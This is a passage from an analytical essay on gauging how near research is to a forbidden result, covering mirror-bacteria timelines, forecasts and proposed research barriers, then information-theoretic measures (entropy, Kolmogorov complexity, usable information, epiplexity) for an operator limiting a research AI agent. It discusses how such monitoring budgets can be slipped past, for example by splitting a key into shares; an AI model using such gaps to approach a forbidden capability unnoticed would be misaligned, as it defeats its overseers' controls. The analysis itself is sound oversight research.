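Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. No such organism exists, and evolution couldn't produce one because it proceeds in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Someone would have to build it in a laboratory.

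*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune defences depend on molecules fitting together, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The 38 scientists who wrote the paper could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

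The danger is also a prediction about something nobody has observed. *Mirror life* (Government Office for Science, 2025) summarises a UK government roundtable in January 2025, where experts pointed out that the same mismatch could make mirror bacteria worse at causing disease, and that nobody knows how the two effects balance. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports a poll from an October 2025 workshop attended by about 125 biosafety officers, scientists and policy staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% answered "don't know". The other answers ranged from slightly to extremely risky, and nobody chose "not risky at all".

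Single mirror molecules are much less worrying and quite useful. The body breaks them down slowly and tends not to mount an immune reaction against them, and both properties are good in a drug. According to Gillum and colleagues, several are in clinical trials, including for anaemia and cancer. Mirror DNA might also store data durably. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on this research, so the rule they propose has the same form as the factoring agent's.

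### Estimates in years

Members of the same group gave more specific figures in *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. They estimated that mirror bacteria were 15 to 30 years away by default, and more than 10 years away with an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. The slides describe these timelines as highly uncertain and give no method for them.

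We can't tell from the two figures how much time the money would save, because "more than 10 years" has no upper limit and so overlaps with the default range. If the funded effort took 11 years and the default was 30, the money would save 19 years, but it would save nothing if both took 15. James Smith, who directs a fund for discussions of mirror life and co-wrote the 2024 article, later said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people estimate something like $500 million to $1 billion would be sufficient.

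Most other estimates are similar but vaguer. Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability was likely at least a decade away. The UK roundtable found some consensus on "at least decades", but didn't rule out a breakthrough that would speed up progress. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) also put it at ten years or more, but thought that focus, resources and innovation might well shorten this. In the slides, even a billion-dollar effort takes more than ten years, so the two sources conflict on the most important case, a determined actor with money.

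Agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people produced them. Two of the roundtable's twelve participants had co-written the 2024 article. One of the researchers behind a 2026 strategy report by RAND, an American research institute, had also co-written it. According to the RAND report, mirror life could become a reality within the next few decades.

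A minimum estimate such as "at least a decade" also can't measure progress, because someone could repeat it every year until 2035 without contradicting earlier estimates.

### Forecasts of earlier milestones

RAND has also asked forecasters about intermediate results. In July 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probability estimates from a crowd, opened a set of questions to help identify milestones and bottlenecks on the way to mirror life. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that scientists would assemble a non-mirror ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, entirely from synthetic parts by the end of 2030.

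The consensus fell from about 60% in late July 2025 to 36% at the end of October. By mid-December it was 38%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. A drop of that size could reflect bad news from laboratories or just a few new forecasters joining. The question was unscored, so forecasters lost nothing by being wrong, and it closed to new forecasts four and a half years before its deadline. The consensus figure also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed.

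The reason for asking about an ordinary ribosome is more useful than the percentage. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will scientists be able to assemble a ribosome in vitro* (2025) explains that a mirror version is unlikely to be feasible before the ordinary one. That is a claim about order, and it allows some arithmetic. If milestone *A* has to come before result *B*, then for any date *t*,

P(*B* by *t*) ≤ P(*A* by *t*).

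The same forecasters gave a 10% chance that scientists would create an ordinary cell from synthetic components by January 2035. The UK roundtable considered such a cell a prerequisite for mirror life. If both are right, the chance of a mirror bacterium by that date is at most 10%, however likely the later steps are.

But Adamala and colleagues consider other routes plausible, and at least one of them would skip that stage. The inequality then becomes

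P(*B* by *t*) ≤ P(*A* by *t*) + P(*B* by *t* on a route without *A*).

If such a route had a 3% chance of success, the upper bound would rise to 13%. The forecasters' 10% is therefore an upper bound only if the other routes have a negligible chance of success.

### Barriers on a slippery slope

Forecasts don't determine which research to allow. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, complained that the 2024 article had left this unclear. Readers might conclude that everything is allowed until making a mirror bacterium is almost trivial, or that nothing is allowed which could ever help, which would stop all biochemistry because the whole field produces such knowledge. Two of the five authors had signed the 2024 article, and all five agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria.

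Evans and colleagues propose barriers on the path to mirror bacteria, where researchers would stop while scientists and the public reconsider the risks and benefits. A good barrier makes clear which side a piece of work is on and gives a reason to stop there rather than a little further on. Their model is a line that has held for about 50 years in human gene editing, between changes that affect only the patient and changes that descendants inherit. They contrast it with a rule that allows editing only for "serious" disease. Most people would call sickle cell disease serious, but they would disagree about deafness, so researchers could move from one case to the next without ever clearly crossing a line.

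The earliest of the five candidate barriers for mirror life is making an ordinary ribosome from scratch. Stopping there would be very cautious, but it would also rule out useful research unrelated to mirror life. The latest is preventing a finished mirror cell from living outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues had already rejected safeguards of that kind because someone could remove them fairly easily once the cell existed.

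Between these extremes, Evans and colleagues suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now. They give three reasons: everyone would know when somebody had made one, a mirror cell can't live without one, and the next clear barrier is "considerably closer" to a finished mirror cell. They offer no unit for measuring the distance in the third reason.

The UK roundtable mentioned another kind of limit, a cap on the length of mirror DNA that anyone may make. Length, like the number of centrifuges, is easy to measure. But it varies continuously, so Evans and colleagues would presumably ask why the cap should be at one length rather than a slightly greater one.

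### How steep the slope is after a mirror ribosome

The National Academies held a two-day workshop on mirror-image biology in September 2025. One participant, Andrew Ellington, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a route to self-replication. Joel Schneider thought there might be significant technical hurdles between the ribosome and a self-replicating organism, and Nicholas Adams expected natural barriers to limit progress. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop proceedings, records these as individual remarks, not as a consensus. The open technical questions it lists include how steep the slope is after a mirror ribosome and what the next experiment would be.

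Suppose a mirror bacterium is 20 years away. A mirror ribosome might take 5 of those years and the remaining steps 15, or it might take 18 and the remaining steps 2. The milestones come in the same order either way, and nothing the workshop's participants agreed on distinguishes the two cases. In the first case, a ban on mirror ribosomes would block useful drug research long before there was any danger, while in the second it would come just in time.

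Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, warned against pauses with no stated end. After a 2015 summit on gene editing, the organisers advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus". They never defined the term, so in her view the moratorium was in effect a ban. She also advised looking for obstacles that slow a technology even without rules. In the 1990s people feared that parents would screen embryos for frivolous traits, but few did, because screening requires in vitro fertilisation, which is expensive and unpleasant. The hurdles beyond a mirror ribosome might slow people down in the same way, but probably not permanently, because once somebody overcomes a technical hurdle and publishes the method, others can use it.

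Participants at the October workshop proposed something close to Evans and colleagues' barriers. Work on mirror molecules would continue under existing rules, and attempts to make mirror organisms would face strict scrutiny or a ban. In the "yellow zone" between them, specified milestones called "evidence gates" would trigger a review. Gillum and colleagues list stopping efforts to create mirror organisms among the points of consensus. Yet only 27% in the poll supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at that goal, while 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

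### People who don't stop at the line

A barrier stops only researchers who respect it. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist at RAND replies to Evans and colleagues that they paid too little attention to people who want to cause catastrophic harm. Such people can't currently do the long and expensive foundational research on their own, but they could use the results of legitimate laboratories. The scientist therefore wants a firebreak, a gap so wide that an illegitimate actor could not cross it alone, and accepts that this may also rule out some beneficial research.

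The disagreement is partly about whose distance to measure. Suppose a well-funded university respects the barrier by stopping at a mirror ribosome, then publishes its methods. The university may still be ten years from a mirror bacterium, but its methods could bring a small hostile group from fifty years away to fifteen. The width of a firebreak therefore depends on what a group that would continue past it could do with everything published so far.

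Adamala and colleagues had similarly wanted regulation to leave anyone attempting mirror bacteria with several steps that are scientifically hard, expensive and slow. They also wanted governments to review the rules as new routes open up. This is a better specification than a single red line because it describes what someone attempting mirror bacteria must still lack, but it doesn't define how many steps or years are enough.

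### Whether milestones give enough warning

In the July 2026 RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues are more pessimistic about watching for milestones. They argue that there are few reliable early warning signs, so adapting the rules as the science develops offers little protection. Waiting until a mirror organism exists would be worse, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They want prevention to begin now, with laws, treaties and talks with China proceeding in parallel because each takes a long time.

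A mirror ribosome looks like an obvious counterexample. It would be unmistakable, and it has to come before a mirror cell. But an unmistakable milestone can still give too little warning. Let *L* be the time from the milestone to the forbidden result, *a* the time before the authorities learn of the milestone, and *R* the time they need to respond. The warning is early enough only if

*L* > *a* + *R*.

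The delay *a* can be considerable. Michael Imperiale, who advised the US government on biosecurity, told the September workshop about a 2011 dispute over experiments that had made bird flu more transmissible. The government learned of the experiments when the laboratories submitted them for publication. If it took a year to learn of a mirror ribosome and five years to agree on a treaty, *L* would have to exceed six years. The warning would leave time to spare if 15 years remained after the ribosome, but would be useless if only 2 did. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so Kalra and colleagues are right not to rely on the warning.

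Kalra and colleagues' argument is weaker against a line everyone agrees on in advance. Researchers who stop at a mirror ribosome don't need a warning, however short the remaining distance is. Kalra and colleagues also recommend monitoring and verification, which assume that outsiders can see at least some of the work. So their objection applies mainly to evidence gates, if passing a gate starts the discussion. The remaining distance still matters for researchers who ignore the line, because it determines how long they would need to finish.

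A geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who replied alongside the RAND scientist and supports Evans and colleagues, admitted to missing "the early warning signs of mirror life" despite working on both mirror cells and biosafety. These were signs that the work was dangerous, not that it was nearly finished. Someone who understands every step of their own work may still miss its implications in other fields. The geneticist had been working on one part of the problem, and the worrying implications lay in ecology and medicine.

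### Missing hurdles and missing routes

If the graph of steps is unfinished, its shortest path may be too long because a route is missing, or too short because a hurdle is missing. Both kinds of omission are likely here. Adamala and colleagues expect science to open additional routes, and participants in the UK roundtable thought there may be intermediate stages between molecules and a living cell that nobody can foresee yet. The number of known steps is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the distance.

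The order of the milestones is more dependable, though not equally so for all of them. A mirror cell needs a mirror ribosome however it is built, because of what a cell has to do. Whether an ordinary synthetic cell has to come first depends on the route. For an actor who hasn't reached a milestone that every route must pass, the minimum distance is the time that actor needs to reach it. The map gives no minimum once the actor has reached the last such milestone, which is when an accurate figure would matter most.

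That minimum also shrinks as tools improve. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the range of actors who might try, as quoted in BBC Science Focus. The order of the milestones could stay the same while each became easier to reach. In its brief, the board asks governments to define clear "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, according to United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*.

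The factoring agent's operator would notice a milestone sooner than a government would, because the operator can read the agent's notes every day instead of waiting for a publication. Choosing the milestones would be harder, because nobody can name a lemma that every fast factoring method must contain, whereas a cell has parts it can't do without. The operator could forbid the five lemmas that look most likely to lead to a fast method, and the agent might still find one that uses none of them.

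## Measuring the distance in bits

Counting steps or milestones requires somebody to know or guess the route. Information theory offers a way to measure distance without one. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an answer, measured in bits. The operator could therefore measure distance as the uncertainty about the forbidden answer that remains for someone who has the whole knowledge stock.

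### Entropy and what remains unknown

If a quantity *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = sum of *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)) over all values *x*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A random key of 20 binary digits has about a million equally likely values and an entropy of 20 bits.

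Conditional entropy, *H*(*F* | *K*), is the uncertainty about *F* that remains on average for someone who knows *K*. Mutual information is the amount by which *K* has reduced the uncertainty:

*I*(*F*; *K*) = *H*(*F*) − *H*(*F* | *K*).

The natural proposal is to measure distance by *H*(*F* | *K*) and closeness by the mutual information. Suppose the forbidden answer is the 20-bit key, and the agent's notes reveal its first five bits. The distance falls from 20 bits to 15, and guessing the rest takes about 16,000 attempts on average instead of about 524,000.

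This measure adds up exactly, which a budget needs. For findings *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

*I*(*F*; *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *I*(*F*; *x*₁) + *I*(*F*; *x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + *I*(*F*; *x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Each term is the number of bits a finding adds to the ones before it. A second copy of a note therefore adds zero bits, whereas a count of papers would count it twice.

Entropy also avoids the problem in Miller's weather example. If heat, rain and wind are independent and each has probability 1/2, someone who knows nothing about the weather lacks 3 bits. She still lacks 3 bits if we describe the weather using "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", because the new words rename the same eight possibilities without changing their probabilities.

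### Five shares of a key

Suppose five notes together determine the 20-bit key. The key's owner could cut it into five pieces of four digits each and put one in each note. The owner could also split the key into five shares, a standard technique for protecting keys. To do this, the owner picks four random strings of 20 digits, then chooses a fifth so that each digit of the key is 1 if an odd number of the shares have a 1 in that position, and 0 otherwise.

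Someone with four shares might find 1, 0, 1 and 1 in the first position. That makes three ones, so the key's first digit is 1 if the missing share has a 0 there, and 0 if it has a 1. Both are equally likely, and the same is true for every other position.

| Notes held | Bits unknown, key cut into pieces | Bits unknown, key split into shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
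| 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is correct about guessing, since a person with four shares can guess no better than a person with none. But it is badly wrong as a measure of the remaining research, because the person with four shares needs only one more note, while the person with none needs five. Combining the notes takes a moment in either case.

If the operator set a budget of 10 bits, the agent would have to stop after two pieces, with 8 bits used. With shares, it would have used nothing after the fourth and 20 bits after the fifth, twice the budget. Unlike Swanson's fish-oil papers, which were readable, any four shares are just random digits, so the operator also couldn't spot the danger by reading them.

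In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) defined leakage about a forbidden answer. They bounded the total leakage across many exchanges by summing the limits for single exchanges and adding a term for the dependence between exchanges. With the five shares, that term would have to cover all 20 bits, because no share leaks anything by itself.

### Why every number is already factored

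Conditional entropy fails in the opposite direction for factoring. Only one pair of primes, 53 and 61, multiplies to 3233. Someone who knows 3233 therefore has zero bits of uncertainty about its prime factors, even if she has never tried to find them. She could find them by dividing 3233 by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the sixteenth, 53.

A 2,048-bit RSA key also has only one pair of prime factors, so the conditional entropy is again zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible answers, so it is the same whether factoring takes sixteen divisions or the 10³⁵ operations of the number field sieve.

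The measure therefore assigns the full distance to someone who needs only one note to get the key, and zero distance to someone who would need billions of years of computing to find the primes. Rescaling can't correct both errors, because the first reading is too high and the second is too low.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers knew about the second problem long before anyone wanted to limit a research agent. In a valid deduction, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so it excludes no possibility that the premises hadn't already excluded. If information means excluding possibilities, deduction never provides any, and a mathematician who knows the axioms has nothing left to learn. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction and asked what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave us nothing new.

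*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) reviews the older replies. Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be psychologically new to us even though it adds nothing to the axioms. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. For simple logic, a truth table is such a notation, because it lists every combination of true and false. A table for three statements has 8 rows, but a table for three hundred has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for anyone to inspect.

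Hintikka objected that "measures of information which are not effectively calculable are well-nigh absurd", since we want such a measure to review what we know. He distinguished depth information, which deduction can't increase, from surface information, which we can calculate. Surface information grows when an argument introduces new objects, such as an extra line in a geometry proof. But he still counted propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") as wholly uninformative, because a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it.

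D'Agostino and Floridi extend his objection to measures that are calculable in principle but not in practice. No known procedure for propositional logic is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think that none exists. D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading deductions by their use of "virtual information", temporary assumptions that the premises don't contain. Suppose either the cook or the gardener did it, and each would have needed a key. To conclude that the culprit had a key, we assume first that it was the cook, then that it was the gardener. Harder arguments nest such assumptions, and the depth of the nesting measures how informative the deduction is. At any fixed depth, a computer can check what follows in polynomial time, but the time needed grows with the depth.

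Factoring fits this scheme. The rules of binary multiplication turn "*p* times *q* is 3233" into a formula of propositional logic that implies the factors. Six nested assumptions are enough to find them, one for each binary digit of 53. Trying the digits of an RSA-2048 prime would take about 1,024. The depth grows with the size of the number, as a distance should. But these figures come from the crudest method, and a better argument may need far fewer assumptions. Nobody knows how few, so an operator would have only an upper limit on the distance.

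The theory of information behind the puzzle also has the odd consequence that a contradiction carries the most information, because less probable statements carry more information and a contradiction has probability zero. An agent that wrote down two incompatible lemmas by mistake would have the most informative notes possible. Floridi proposed counting only true statements as information. De Araújo (2014) points out in *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* that this resolves the paradox about contradictions but not the scandal of deduction, since an agent with only true notes would still count as gaining no information by reasoning from them.

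*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) treats the standard theory's perfect reasoner as an ideal that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow. On that view, the factoring agent's distance should depend on how much computation it can use.

### The shortest program that produces the answer

Entropy also requires probabilities, and it's unclear what the probability of a particular factoring method would be. Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't need probabilities, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million digits of 0101… have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

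The conditional complexity *C*(*F* | *K*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *F* when given *K* as input. (Most authors use *K* for the complexity itself, but here it stands for the stock.) This is an appealing definition of what is missing, because the program contains exactly what someone would have to add to the stock to obtain *F*. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

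For the factoring agent, this measure fails in almost the same way as entropy. A program that tries one divisor after another takes perhaps a few hundred bits to write, and the same program works for both 3233 and a 617-digit number. The distance to the primes of any key is therefore at most a few hundred bits, even though the program would need far more than a trillion years to factor the larger number.

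Measuring the distance to the method instead of the primes doesn't help. If a method that meets the thirty-day criterion exists, a short program can find it. The program generates practice keys from known primes, goes through all possible programs in order of length, runs each one for as many operations as the team could perform, and stops at the first that recovers the primes every time. Even an agent that had never read about factoring would therefore be at most a few thousand bits from the method. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the equivalent point about theorems. Any provable theorem can be proved by going through all possible proofs, so by classical measures a training set provides no information for the task.

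Nobody can calculate the measure in general, either. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program under a million bits can print that string. So no program can compute the complexity of every string.

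We can still get upper limits, since any program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is no greater than the program's length. Lower limits are harder. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for every formal system there is a constant such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds the constant, even though nearly all long strings exceed it. The constant is often no more than a few thousand bits. This is a problem for an operator who wants to enforce a margin, because somebody might show that the agent is close to the result, but nobody could prove that it is more than a few thousand bits away.

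### Adding the running time

Leonid Levin's measure, *Kt*, charges for computation as well as length. Each program that produces the answer from the stock gets a cost, and the distance is the lowest:

*Kt*(*F* | *K*) = min [length of the program in bits + log₂(its running time)].

The logarithm comes from the time a blind search takes. Such a search can run all programs side by side, giving a program of length *l* about 2⁻*ˡ* of the computing time. A program that needs *t* steps then finishes after about 2*ˡ* × *t* steps in total, and the logarithm of this number is *l* + log₂ *t*. Each extra bit therefore doubles the search time, whether the program is one bit longer or needs twice as many steps.

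The target could instead be the two primes of a particular 2,048-bit key. Someone without a good method could use a program that contains the smaller prime and prints it, for a total of a little over 1,000 bits. Trial division has about the same total, because its program is short but its running time adds around 1,000 bits. If the notes already contain the number field sieve, a short command can start it, and its 10³⁵ operations add only 116 bits.

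Suppose the team's rented cluster does 10¹⁵ operations a second. In thirty days it can do about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, or 71 bits. The team with the sieve is then 45 bits short of its target, where each bit is one halving of the work. A tenfold improvement in the code would remove 3.3 of those bits. This measure is usable because it has a definite meaning, refers to a stated actor, and changes before the agent reaches the capability.

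The bit scale is easy to misread because each additional bit doubles the computing time. The sieve reduced the work required from about 1,000 bits to 116. That is most of the way to 71, but the remaining 45 bits are still a factor of 35 trillion in computing time.

*Kt* corrects the error with 3233 but not the error with the shares. Anyone with four shares still has to supply or search through 20 bits, and the fifth share removes all 20. Similarly, half of a fast factoring method doesn't speed up any calculation, so the distance to the primes stays at 45 bits until the agent has the other half.

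The operator could avoid this by measuring the distance to the method itself. If the shortest adequate program were 5,000 bits long and the notes already contained 3,000 bits of it, the remaining distance would be around 2,000 bits, plus a little for running time. But only someone who had the program could do that subtraction. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, *Kt* is computable in principle, because a program that runs for too long can't have the lowest *Kt*. However, computing it exactly means carrying out the search, which ends by producing the forbidden method.

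*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* also connects bits to time from the side of the data. Its main theorem concerns the largest speed-up that past data can give to a general problem solver:

log(speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*),

where *D* is the data, *h* is the solution, and *I* is their algorithmic mutual information, roughly the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution. Notes that share 30 bits with a solution could thus cut the search by a factor of a billion at best. This is close to what an operator wants to know about the agent's notes, but evaluating the right-hand side again requires the solution.

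### Usable information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, knew that his theory describes an observer with unlimited computing power. In his sense, an encrypted message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because such an observer could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this observer with one limited to a set of prediction methods, called the predictive family *V*.

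Each method in *V* takes some side information *x* and returns a probability for every possible value of *Y*, the quantity we want to predict. The uncertainty that remains is the average surprise under the best method in the family:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of log(1/*f*[*x*](*y*)) that any *f* in *V* achieves.

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity without the side information. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the difference:

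*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

The family *V* must let the observer ignore *X*, so the result is never negative. If *V* contains every possible method, the result equals Shannon's mutual information.

Factoring shows the effect. Let *Y* be the second-lowest binary digit of a number's smaller prime factor. For 3233, the smaller prime is 53, or 110101 in binary, so the digit is 0. Let *V* contain everything a laptop can do in an hour. A laptop can factor numbers as small as 3233 in that time, so the usable information is 1 bit. For a 2,048-bit key, nobody knows how to predict this digit better than chance with an hour on a laptop, so the usable information is about zero. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit in both cases.

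In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information they contain about something else. Usable information can increase, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with RSA. A program that has to judge what a message is about gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text and plenty from the decrypted text, although anyone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information. Similarly, an agent could come measurably closer to a result just by thinking, and entropy would not show this progress.

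The measure also depends on direction. Two primes give full usable information about their product, because multiplying is easy, but the product gives almost none about the primes.

Usable information is easier to estimate than most of the quantities above. Without having a fast method, an examiner could generate thousands of prime pairs, multiply them, train a predictor on the results, and test it. Xu and colleagues prove that such an estimate is probably close to the true value if the family isn't too complex and the predictions are never too extreme. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling them halves it. The guarantee assumes that the examiner has found the family's best predictor for those examples. If training stops at a worse one, the key looks safer than it is, much as poor elicitation makes a model look weaker in a test.

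### Choosing the observer

The family *V* can specify the actor and the resources. For the small team, *V* could contain every program that recovers primes within thirty days on the rented cluster. The distance would then be the team's remaining uncertainty about the smaller prime, which is roughly 1,000 bits if no such program exists.

But if a fast factoring method does exist, it is one of the programs in *V*, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The definition takes the best method in the family, so the distance would be zero for everyone today. The measured distance therefore depends on whether a fast method exists, not on what the agent knows. Finzi and colleagues raise this objection more generally, noting that the constraint limits the time it takes to use a predictor but not the time it takes to find one.

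The operator could restrict *V* to methods the agent already has or could easily assemble. This ties the measure to the knowledge stock, but the operator must then decide what counts as easy to assemble, and that is most of the original question.

A family that is too small causes the opposite error. Suppose *V* contained only methods that add up the digits of the shares with fixed weights. No such method can distinguish an odd number of ones from an even number, so the key would seem completely unknown even with all five shares, although anyone could work it out by hand.

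Even a well-chosen family doesn't prevent large jumps. In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed that about half the digits of one prime, starting with the most significant, are enough to recover the rest quickly. If the agent learned the smaller prime of a key one binary digit at a time in that order, the distance for a team that knows Coppersmith's method would fall by one bit per digit from about 1,000 to about 500, and then drop to zero almost at once. A margin of 400 bits would have looked cautious but would not have stopped the agent in time.

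### Epiplexity

The measures so far mostly describe how much of an answer is missing. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, instead describes how much method a limited observer can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues published it in January 2026 as a guide to choosing training data for AI models.

Suppose we want to record a set of data as briefly as possible. We first write down a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible data, then use it to encode the actual data, at a cost of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits. A better program costs more to write but makes the rest shorter. Let *P*\* be the program that minimises the total,

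|*P*| + average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)),

among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, where |*P*| is the program's length. The epiplexity *S*ₜ(*X*) is the length of *P*\*. The other part of the total is the time-bounded entropy *H*ₜ(*X*), which is what still looks random to an observer with that much time.

Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats every string as equally likely. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a good pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity and nearly the highest possible entropy, even though a short program produced it. Text has more epiplexity because it contains patterns worth writing into the program.

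They also mention primes and their products as an example of how the order of the data matters. An observer who gets two random 1,024-bit primes first has about 2,000 bits to learn and can then calculate the product. One who gets the product first has about 2,000 bits to learn and then, without a fast way to factor it, about another 1,000 for the primes. An observer with unlimited computing power would have about 2,000 bits to learn in either order.

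Conditional epiplexity measures how long the additional program has to be, given something such as the agent's notes. This looks like the distance to a method. Suppose the data are 100 keys with their primes, *T* allows thirty days for each key, and a fast method exists that takes 10,000 bits to write down. Recording the primes would take about 100,000 bits, so the best program contains the method, and the epiplexity is 10,000 bits. If the notes already contain everything except one 500-bit lemma, the conditional epiplexity is about 500 bits.

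The result depends on how many keys we include, even if the agent stays the same. With five keys, recording the primes directly takes only 5,000 bits, so including the method would add more bits than it saves, and the epiplexity is almost zero.

The 500 bits are also hard to interpret, because a lemma of that length fits into about sixty characters but could take an afternoon or a century to find. The definition still uses the best program that runs within the time limit, even if nobody has found it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a static, in-principle quantity that doesn't depend on how anyone does the learning.

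### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error on each new piece of data during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and its final level. If a model's loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 bits over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is half of 6 × 1,000,000, so the model has learned about 3 million bits of structure.

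The more rigorous method trains a second model on text that the first one generates, and adds up the differences between the two models' predictions. This takes two to ten times as long as estimating from the loss curve. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. A cap of a million bits would therefore be several times stricter under the loss-curve method, so anyone writing a rule would have to specify which method to use.

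For the factoring agent, the estimate has a more serious gap. If the operator trains a network on keys and their primes and it doesn't discover a fast method, the loss stays flat, so the area and the estimated epiplexity are both zero. The result would be the same if no fast method existed. Finzi and colleagues saw a similarly flat curve when they trained models to predict the output of rule 30, a simple process that scrambles rows of binary digits. In another rule 30 experiment, they hid some of the starting digits, and the computation needed for the loss to settle grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, as it would if the model had to try every combination.

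More computing power can even lower the reading if it lets a model find a shortcut, so a lower reading doesn't always mean that a model has learned less. With rule 54, a related process that produces moving patterns, models with limited computation learned more and more of the patterns, and their epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computation, a different kind of model did better, probably by running the simple rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

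In some cases, data with higher epiplexity produced more capable models. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the moves before the final position or after it. Putting the position first gave a higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to work out how the game could have reached that position. After further training, the models trained with the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging who was ahead.

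Finzi and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its content. If the factoring agent spent a month learning chess, the epiplexity of what it had read could rise a great deal while its distance from the forbidden method stayed the same. Unless the operator uses the conditional version, epiplexity is therefore only a more sophisticated way of counting papers. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that existing estimation methods don't naturally give a signal for each batch of data with little computation, so an operator who wanted a reading after every finding would have to run a lot of training.

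### What would *F* be?

Each of these measures except plain epiplexity requires replacing *F* with either a specific answer or a probability for every possible answer. Secrets such as a secret key, a password or the name of an informant have both, so an operator could sensibly track an agent's knowledge of them in bits, as long as no shares are involved.

A fast factoring method has neither. Many different programs would meet the thirty-day criterion, each with countless trivial variations, and the agent needs only one, so the distance would have to be the distance to the nearest of them. To measure it in entropy, the operator would need a probability distribution over methods that nobody has thought of.

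The operator could use a related question that does have a short list of answers, such as whether a polynomial-time method exists. Suppose the agent's findings raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, but the agent has no method yet. The entropy would fall by the same amount if the findings lowered the probability to 10%, which would suggest that no such method exists.

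The random keys and primes in the examples above give a proper distribution because anyone can generate the primes first. Few other capabilities allow this. For making a mirror bacterium, for example, there is no supply of solved cases to test predictions on. A written protocol could serve as the target string, but it would leave out the part of the capability that depends on people's manual skill and equipment.

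Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) face this difficulty in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, which does not concern forbidden results. They measure what an agent has learned by the mutual information between its internal state and a variable *Z* that describes its environment. They acknowledge that complex real-world domains may have no unique, objective choice of *Z*, so they make the choice part of the benchmark and advise keeping it fixed when comparing systems. That is reasonable for comparing the efficiency of two machines. An operator could likewise fix *F* as one particular factoring method and compare readings from month to month, but the agent might meanwhile be getting close to a different method.

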